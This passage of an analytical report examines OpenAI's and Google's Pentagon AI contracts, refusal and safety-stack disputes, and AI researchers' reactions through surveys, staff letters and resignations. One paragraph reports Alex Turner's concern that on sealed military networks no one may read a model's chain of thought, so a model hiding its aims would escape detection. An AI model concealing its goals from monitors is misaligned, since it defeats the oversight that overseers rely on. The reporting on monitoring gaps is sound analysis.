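Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for the clause. That fits Defense Secretary Hegseth's January memo against suppliers' restrictions. Tillipman thinks the memo's wording covers technical guardrails as well as contract terms. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, has drafted a similar rule that would forbid AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's "discretionary policies".

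A duty to keep refusals low would also conflict with OpenAI's claim to "full discretion" over its safety stack. If a classifier blocks a lawful request, the Pentagon can cite "all lawful purposes" and OpenAI its discretion. Washington Technology identifies this as the central tension in the agreement, and the clause that would resolve it is not public. OpenAI may have more practical control than Anthropic asked for if its discretion prevails, but it has very little if the Pentagon can override the safety stack.

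### Who decides on a use

Washington Technology explains that contractors restrict the government's use of their products all the time, and that when the government buys commercial software, it starts from the seller's usual terms, including the rules on acceptable use. The Pentagon's position that a supplier doesn't decide how the military lawfully uses what it buys is therefore wrong as a description of ordinary contracting.

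Altman has nonetheless accepted much of the Pentagon's view. "You do not get to make operational decisions", he told staff in March, according to Tillipman. He also said on X that Anthropic may have wanted more operational control than OpenAI did. He expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want", which gives OpenAI a reason to be careful about how often it refuses.

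In July OpenAI set out principles for national security work. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says they apply to the company's existing work with the Pentagon. Under the principles, decisions about force and privacy "belong to" governments that are accountable to their publics and act within the rule of law. But OpenAI promises not to support uses that conflict with the principles, whoever the partner is. If a partner's conduct keeps conflicting with them, OpenAI may "narrow, suspend, or end" the partnership.

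The principles are more specific than the four values OpenAI published in 2024. They rule out using AI domestically to infer sensitive traits about identifiable people and then disadvantage them, or to retaliate against anyone for exercising their rights. OpenAI does not rule out targeting, but promises "heightened scrutiny" of systems that automate much of it. Reviewers are to consider how close a system comes to the use of force and whether people can manage the system effectively. OpenAI gives no error rate or other result that would make a system fail the review, and will develop the standard through internal precedents, which it compares to case law. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell whether the precedents are getting stricter.

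The principles on autonomous weapons seem looser than the red line OpenAI announced in February, which was "no use" of its technology to direct them. OpenAI now explains that appropriate human judgement doesn't require a human decision on every action a system takes. People can instead set the type of target, the area and the time limit in advance, so the drone hunting tanks in its ten-kilometre square could qualify. OpenAI maintains that the February restrictions are consistent with the principles, and Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was still describing a flat ban on 26 November. The principles and a flat ban can coexist if the contract keeps the ban, but the published contract clause has exceptions too.

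Principles that OpenAI publishes about its own conduct can't take away a right the Pentagon already has under a signed contract. OpenAI would have to get those principles into the agreement or rely on the Pentagon not to object.

In August OpenAI offered tools to help public institutions oversee national security uses of AI. The institutions would control the evidence and findings, and only authorised officials would see them. This is a sensible way to keep a supplier from supervising its own customer, but it also means a reviewer could find a breach of OpenAI's contract and OpenAI might never hear of it.

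### Refusing the next stage

A lab that has signed a contract allowing use for all lawful purposes can still refuse some later stages quite easily. OpenAI can keep its models away from the NSA by not signing the new agreement that such work would require. It can probably keep them off drones the same way, since it says the current contract covers only cloud deployment.

OpenAI would find it much harder to refuse a new task for an existing customer. For example, a military command that has used the model for six months to forecast spare parts might now want it to rank targets, with an officer approving each strike. The use would be lawful, the customer would already be covered and the model would stay in the cloud. If OpenAI thought its tests were inadequate, it would have to block the requests with its safety stack, withhold the model that does the job best, or try to leave the contract,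 because no published clause requires its consent. The Pentagon could challenge any of these as a breach, and after what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI would also have to consider the possibility of a designation.

Under the contract, OpenAI can clearly block new customers and new devices, but it may not be able to block the move from office work to targeting, the step that worries Barak and Sarah Shoker. OpenAI could still persuade the Pentagon to wait, and officials might well agree if the tool makes mistakes. The staged approach would then depend on the Pentagon's willingness to hold off.

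A better contract could list the approved tasks and require a signature before anyone adds another, just as the current one requires a new agreement for the intelligence agencies. The law on other transactions allows this because it lets the parties write their own terms. The obstacle is Hegseth's memo, which ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. But the Pentagon agreed to exclude the NSA after that memo, so it doesn't treat every limit as a violation of the policy.

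According to The Intercept, OpenAI's 2025 deal runs for two years. If the classified agreement keeps that term, it expires in the summer of 2027. OpenAI may then have another chance to make target selection subject to a separate signature, or it could decline to renew.

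## How AI researchers divide: surveys, letters and resignations

If many OpenAI researchers were ready to leave over target selection, the company would have more reason to insist on a separate signature for it, but nobody outside the company knows how many are. No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked AI researchers what they think of military work, so the evidence consists of two older surveys, a series of staff letters and a few resignations.

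### What researchers said in 2019 and 2020

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They emailed 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Each respondent considered two of three military uses of AI and rated their support for researchers in their own country working on them, from −2 (strong opposition) to 2 (strong support).

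| Military use | Average answer | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | −0.3 | 20% |
| Logistics | 0.5 | 6% |

Strong opposition to weapons was nearly ten times as common as strong opposition to logistics. A lab that starts with logistics is therefore doing work that few researchers strongly oppose, but it should expect more opposition as it moves towards weapons, even if it moves carefully.

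The mild answer on surveillance is a little surprising, because the same researchers put preventing mass surveillance among the five most important problems in governing AI. But the question covered tools for intelligence agencies in general, including tools for watching foreign armies, so the answer is weak evidence of how researchers would view surveillance of their fellow citizens.

Zhang and colleagues also asked opponents what they would do if their own organisation took on the work. Of those who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 42% said they would resign or threaten to, which comes to 31% of all respondents. A far smaller share of Google DeepMind's staff seems to have left over the Pentagon deal. This doesn't show that people were bluffing in 2019, because the question described an employer that had decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, whereas Google says its military agreements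 restrict them. A researcher who gave that answer could therefore stay at Google without contradicting it. Some may also have privately threatened to resign.

For the other survey, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) used LinkedIn to find people with AI skills at American companies. They emailed about 4,000 of them in the spring of 2020 and got 160 responses, a rate of 4%. They asked whether people felt "negative, neutral, or positive" about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project. About 38% felt positive, slightly more were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative.

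Each respondent then considered one of five imaginary contracts. Of those given a contract for predicting extreme weather to help American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% of those given one for augmented reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective. Only 19 people considered the headset contract, and eight were willing, so the margin of error is about 22 percentage points. Respondents were also more willing to work on disaster relief than on the Pentagon's back-office systems. The staged approach, which usually starts with paperwork because it is low-risk, therefore doesn't start with the work these people found most appealing.

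The two surveys don't really conflict. The first covered weapons that kill without human control, while the contract closest to combat in the second was for a headset. The first survey's respondents were conference authors, who work all over the world and include many academics, while most respondents to the second were American citizens at large companies.

Both surveys predate ChatGPT, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and Google's decision to drop its ban on weapons work. Opinion may have moved in either direction since then. The invasion may have made researchers more sympathetic to defence work, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic may have made them less so.

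Recent polls of the public can't replace a survey of researchers. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 1,976 American adults. In it, 53% thought AI companies should be able to restrict uses like domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29% thought companies must give the military full access. But researchers may differ from the public. In 2019, those working in the United States rated their trust in the American military at an average of 0.73 out of 3, compared with the public's 1.56 a year earlier. If that difference persists, researchers probably favour company limits by a wider margin than the public does, but this is a guess.

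### What the letters asked for

The staff letters are more recent than the surveys, but their signers wanted different things.

| Date | Signers | Request |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Nearly 200 at Google DeepMind | End military access to DeepMind's technology |
| February 2026 | About 250 at Google DeepMind and Google Research | Stop any deal that crosses basic red lines |
| February to March 2026 | 691 at Google and 96 at OpenAI | Keep the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic defended |
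| April 2026 | More than 600 at Google | Refuse classified work |

The 2024 letter went furthest. About 5% of DeepMind's staff signed it, according to TIME. The signers wrote that "any involvement with military and weapon manufacturing" went against the lab's mission. They asked its leaders to investigate whether armies and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, cut off military users, and set up a body to keep them out. The letter linked to reports about Google's contract with Israel, though the signers said they took no position on any particular conflict.

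At a staff meeting that June, DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, replied that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. She added that Google's cloud customers had to follow its terms of service. Her assurance about weapons did not cover what Google sold, which was the signers' concern. TIME reported that by August Google had met none of the three demands. When Google dropped its ban on weapons work the following February, several hundred employees signed a petition to restore it, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*.

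The 2026 open letter "We Will Not Be Divided" was much narrower. Its signers asked Google and OpenAI to hold the two limits that Anthropic was defending. Anthropic had worked on classified networks for well over a year, so people who backed it in this dispute did not necessarily object to classified work. By a Monday morning in early March, 691 Google and 96 OpenAI employees had signed, according to The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI*. The New American is a partisan outlet, but its OpenAI figure agrees with The Atlantic's "nearly 100", as relayed by the news site Hvylya.

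*Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the letter had more than 200 signatures on 26 February, the day before Altman announced OpenAI's deal. At least some people therefore signed before OpenAI had a deal to oppose, and they were supporting limits that Altman said he shared. Hvylya also says the letter emerged hours after the announcement, which would make it look like a revolt against the deal. Some of the 96 probably disliked the deal when they saw it, and others may have thought it protected the limits they wanted.

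Turner organised the February petition inside Google asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose any deal that crossed the red lines. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a footnote said many signers opposed warrantless surveillance of people anywhere in the world. The organisers left that demand out of the main text to improve their chances. Turner now regrets this and thinks they asked for too little by seeking protection only for Americans.

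He also signed the April letter against classified contracts. He didn't think that was the right place to draw the line, but he thought it was better than having no line. Many signers of the February petition wanted more than it asked for, and at least one signer of the April letter wanted less, so a signature shows that someone preferred the text to silence, but not necessarily that they agreed with it.

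In May, a group of DeepMind's British staff asked Google to recognise two unions. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reports that 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind supported the bid. The article doesn't give the number of members, so it is unclear what share of the roughly 1,000 staff who would be covered by recognition supported it. Google replied that no vote to unionise had taken place. The workers wanted Google to stop supplying the American and Israeli militaries and to restore its old weapons pledge. They also asked for an independent ethics body and a personal right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

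The signature counts for these letters can't be added up, because the same people may have signed several of them. Many of the signers from Google may not work on AI.

### Why Turner, Kirsch and Liguori left

Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026, mainly because he felt the company had broken its word. DeepMind's founders sold it to Google in 2014 on the promise that its technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. According to Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind*, senior managers kept telling him through March 2026 that Google's leaders would not sign a deal allowing all lawful uses. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought they would, but persuaded hardly anyone. In late April he learned from a group chat that Google had signed.

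Turner had offered Google an alternative, a 25-page framework that would have permitted logistics work and missile defence. It would have required human control over each use of force and barred Google's AI from profiling people of any nationality who were not already under investigation. If the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use", Google would have asked to see the legal memos behind the uses the Pentagon had in mind. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, sent Turner to two senior policy staff, who never gave him a verdict. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected these terms, but thinks Google could then have walked away.

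Turner's work in AI safety gave him another reason to object. Safety researchers look for signs of deception in a model's "chain of thought", the rough account of its reasoning that it produces while working on a task. Google's staff can't read this record on a sealed military network, and Turner doubts that the military has people trained to do so. A model hiding its aims would be harder to catch there, and it would be close to powerful people and systems. He hopes the military will develop the expertise, which could reduce the problem.

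His account gives only his side. He describes private conversations without quoting them, and reminds readers that they can't check his descriptions. But he doesn't seem to have left for a better offer, since he was unemployed when he published the essay and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

Andreas Kirsch was a senior research scientist at DeepMind when the deal became public. The next day, he posted that he felt "incredibly ashamed" and wondered how he was supposed to do his work, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. He resigned in October, more than five months later. He complained that Google's oversight was "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified settings, and that current models were "not robust enough" for them, according to Financial Express's account of a BBC investigation.

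Besides his doubts about the Pentagon, Kirsch says Google's governance is too weak for the safe development of a future superintelligence, according to another account of the BBC's reporting, Știrile ProTV's *Val de demisii la Google din cauza contractelor militare pentru inteligența artificială*. A better military contract might therefore not have been enough to keep him.

Sofia Liguori, who objected to military use itself, resigned later the same month after three years at the company. According to Mint, she wrote in a farewell letter to colleagues that she no longer believed the technology would benefit society on balance, and she urged them to "stay human". She told the BBC that she left mainly because of Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. She also said she had stopped trusting the company to follow its own ethical values, which was part of Turner's complaint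 too.

Turner knew of one other person who left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security, who wrote that "management has lost its moral compass". Știrile ProTV reports that the BBC spoke to several people who had left DeepMind or were about to leave over military contracts. No later resignation over the contracts seems to have become public by early December.

Other departures are easy to misread. Jeff Dean signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. In March 2026 he signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, and he left Google that summer. In an August update to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner welcomed Dean's departure as honouring the pledge, but acknowledged that no public information linked it to the Pentagon deal. Nolan (2026) describes DeepMind's other troubles that month in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout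 led to the unraveling*.

### Google's reply

A Google spokesperson told the BBC that the company has "a consistent process for reviewing and entering these contracts", which includes checking them against its AI principles and acceptable use policies. The spokesperson also said that employees can raise concerns safely through dedicated channels and that Google has strict policies against retaliation. These comments explain how Google decides to sign a contract, but they don't answer Kirsch's complaint about what Google can see and stop afterwards.

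Google's managers reassured staff in more technical terms that the company was only providing access to its commercial models through an API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a model. Ordinarily the provider can check those requests. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner guesses that requests made on a classified network never reach Google, and the Pentagon's rules for secret networks suggest that he is right. If so, the managers' description is accurate but not very reassuring, because Google couldn't check the requests.

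In Google's favour, Turner reports that the company pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms in February 2026, after an internal ethics review. Officially, it cited a lack of resources. The review can apparently stop a project whose purpose is obvious, but a contract for "any lawful government purpose" doesn't name a particular project that reviewers could reject.

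Hassabis has defended the company's direction. He told an interviewer that the world had become much more dangerous, that nobody could take the victory of democratic values for granted, and that Google therefore needed to work with governments. He also said that its principles had not changed and had always required benefits to substantially outweigh harms. Turner rightly objects that Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing that Google had removed its bans on weapons and surveillance.

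### Researchers who stayed

Most researchers at Google and OpenAI didn't resign, but that doesn't mean they all support the contracts. Someone might stay because they approve of them, hope to improve them, or need the job to keep their visa.

The supporters at OpenAI, named and anonymous, are about as few as the public objectors at Google. One was the researcher who described the company's caution as "measure twice, cut once". Some OpenAI staff reportedly saw the Anduril drone-defence partnership as a sign that the company was handling such work responsibly. Others supported putting ChatGPT on the Pentagon's platform because they didn't want to leave it to Grok. Noam Brown stayed after OpenAI amended its contract, and Boaz Barak accepted work he would have preferred the company not to do. Like the resignations, these cases are anecdotal evidence and deserve the same caution.

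When Aiken and colleagues asked in the 2020 survey for the most convincing reason to join a Pentagon project, about 65% of respondents mentioned doing good, often for their country. One wrote of "helping protect my country and its citizens". Given a list of benefits, most chose interesting problems, and just under half chose the chance to influence the Pentagon. People who already felt positive about the work were more likely to choose influence, so the argument for joining to gain influence may appeal mainly to those who need little persuading.

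The same seems true of arguments about foreign threats. Among respondents who felt positive, 40% said a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to do Pentagon work. Only 9% of those who felt negative, about three people, said the same. If researchers today are similar, warnings about China will win over few of a lab's critics, though they will reassure its supporters.

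People who had worked for an employer with Pentagon contracts also felt more positive. Experience may have eased their fears, or people already comfortable with the military may have been more likely to take those jobs.

Hassabis offers a fuller defence of staying, though he is an executive as well as a scientist. He once tried and failed to negotiate a legal structure that would have protected DeepMind's safety commitments from Google. *Why I left Google DeepMind* quotes a passage from a book about him in which he concludes that a governance board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch". He thinks that lines drawn years in advance will probably be in the wrong places. He would rather earn trust inside the company and take part in the discussion when a safety problem comes up.

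Turner replies that an insider with a say in decisions faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and with shares and friendships to protect. He also points out that the Pentagon deal contains no binding concession to the staff who objected. This is a good but not decisive answer, because outsiders can't see what the deal would have looked like without Hassabis. Turner allows that Hassabis may have prevented something worse.

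### Whom the counts miss

The number of people who sign a letter is only a minimum for how many agree with it. In 2024, 5% of DeepMind's staff put their names to the letter's demands, but the rest included people who agreed and were afraid to sign, as well as people who never saw the letter and supporters of military work.

Fear may keep many people quiet. Liguori told the BBC that staff feel they are "being watched", according to IBTimes UK, and she spoke despite a contract clause restricting her from doing so. A former DeepMind engineer is suing Google, alleging unlawful dismissal after raising concerns inside the company about its sales to Israel, Computer Weekly reports. Google says it prohibits retaliation. But colleagues who hear about the case may keep their names off the next petition even if the engineer wins.

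This makes it hard to compare letters over time. More than 3,000 Google employees signed the petition against Project Maven in 2018, and about 600 signed the letter against classified work in 2026. Opposition may have shrunk, or people may have become more cautious. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power, which supports the second explanation. So do the different outcomes. Google gave up Maven after the protest but signed the 2026 deal anyway, and people are less likely to take a risk they expect to achieve nothing.

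Social pressure can work in the other direction too. When Turner urged colleagues in a DeepMind discussion channel to stand with Anthropic, more than 125 of them responded with a heart. A researcher who favoured the deal might have been reluctant to argue with them. Turner then invited the people who had left hearts to sign his petition. This was a sensible way to organise, but it makes the signatures a poor sample of opinion.

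Journalists have more reason to interview someone who resigns in protest than someone who stays. Resignations also change the makeup of the staff. If 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers oppose military work, and 60 of them leave and are replaced by supporters, opposition falls from 30% to 24% without anyone changing their mind. An anonymous DeepMind employee described this prospect to the BBC as a "changing of the guard".

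Surveys avoid some of these problems, but their low response rates can make the results unrepresentative. If every researcher who ignored the 2019 survey held the same view, the true share strongly opposed to weapons work could have been as low as 10% or as high as 93%. Opinion was surely not that lopsided, and Zhang and colleagues found no worrying sign of bias when they compared respondents with non-respondents, though respondents were more likely to be academics. Aiken and colleagues tried removing references to defence from their invitation, which made no clear difference to the response rate. This is mildly reassuring, as it suggests that the subject wasn't why people ignored the survey.

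### Which objectors safeguards could satisfy

Turner is the clearest example of an objector whom better terms could have satisfied, since he wrote the terms himself. Most signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" may also fall in this group, because they asked for two limits, not an end to defence work. Kirsch is harder to classify because Google could have met his specific complaints by negotiating a veto, gaining more visibility and testing its models longer, but he had also lost confidence in how the company governs AI in general.

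No safeguard would resolve Liguori's objection to making war easier or meet the 2024 letter's demand that Google cut off all military users. The April 2026 letter probably attracted both kinds of people, as Turner's signature suggests.

In the 2019 survey, only 6% of respondents strongly opposed work on military logistics. Someone who opposes even that probably opposes nearly all military work, so researchers who would reject a staged approach at its first step may be a small minority, if opinion hasn't changed much. The 58% who strongly opposed work on autonomous weapons are harder to interpret, because the survey didn't ask for their reasons. Some may have thought the weapons too unreliable, which better testing could change. Others may have thought it wrong for a machine to decide to kill, however accurate it is. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries,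 measures that second view separately, but nobody seems to have asked the researchers who build the models a similar question.

In a 2020 survey by Aiken and colleagues, just over 40% of respondents said a stronger Pentagon commitment on safety would make them more willing to work on its projects. But more than half said the ethical principles the Pentagon had adopted that year made no difference to them, and two thirds hadn't heard of the principles before the survey. A lab that wants to reassure its researchers will therefore probably need to do more than publish principles.

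DeepMind's union organisers requested a personal right to refuse, which might satisfy people who mainly want to avoid personal involvement. In 2019, 75% of those who opposed weapons work said they would avoid doing it themselves, far more than said they would resign. The right is easy to grant when a military project has its own team, but much harder when the Pentagon uses the same general-purpose model as everyone else. A researcher who improves Gemini's reasoning for students also improves it for officers planning a strike, and would have to stop working on Gemini to opt out completely.
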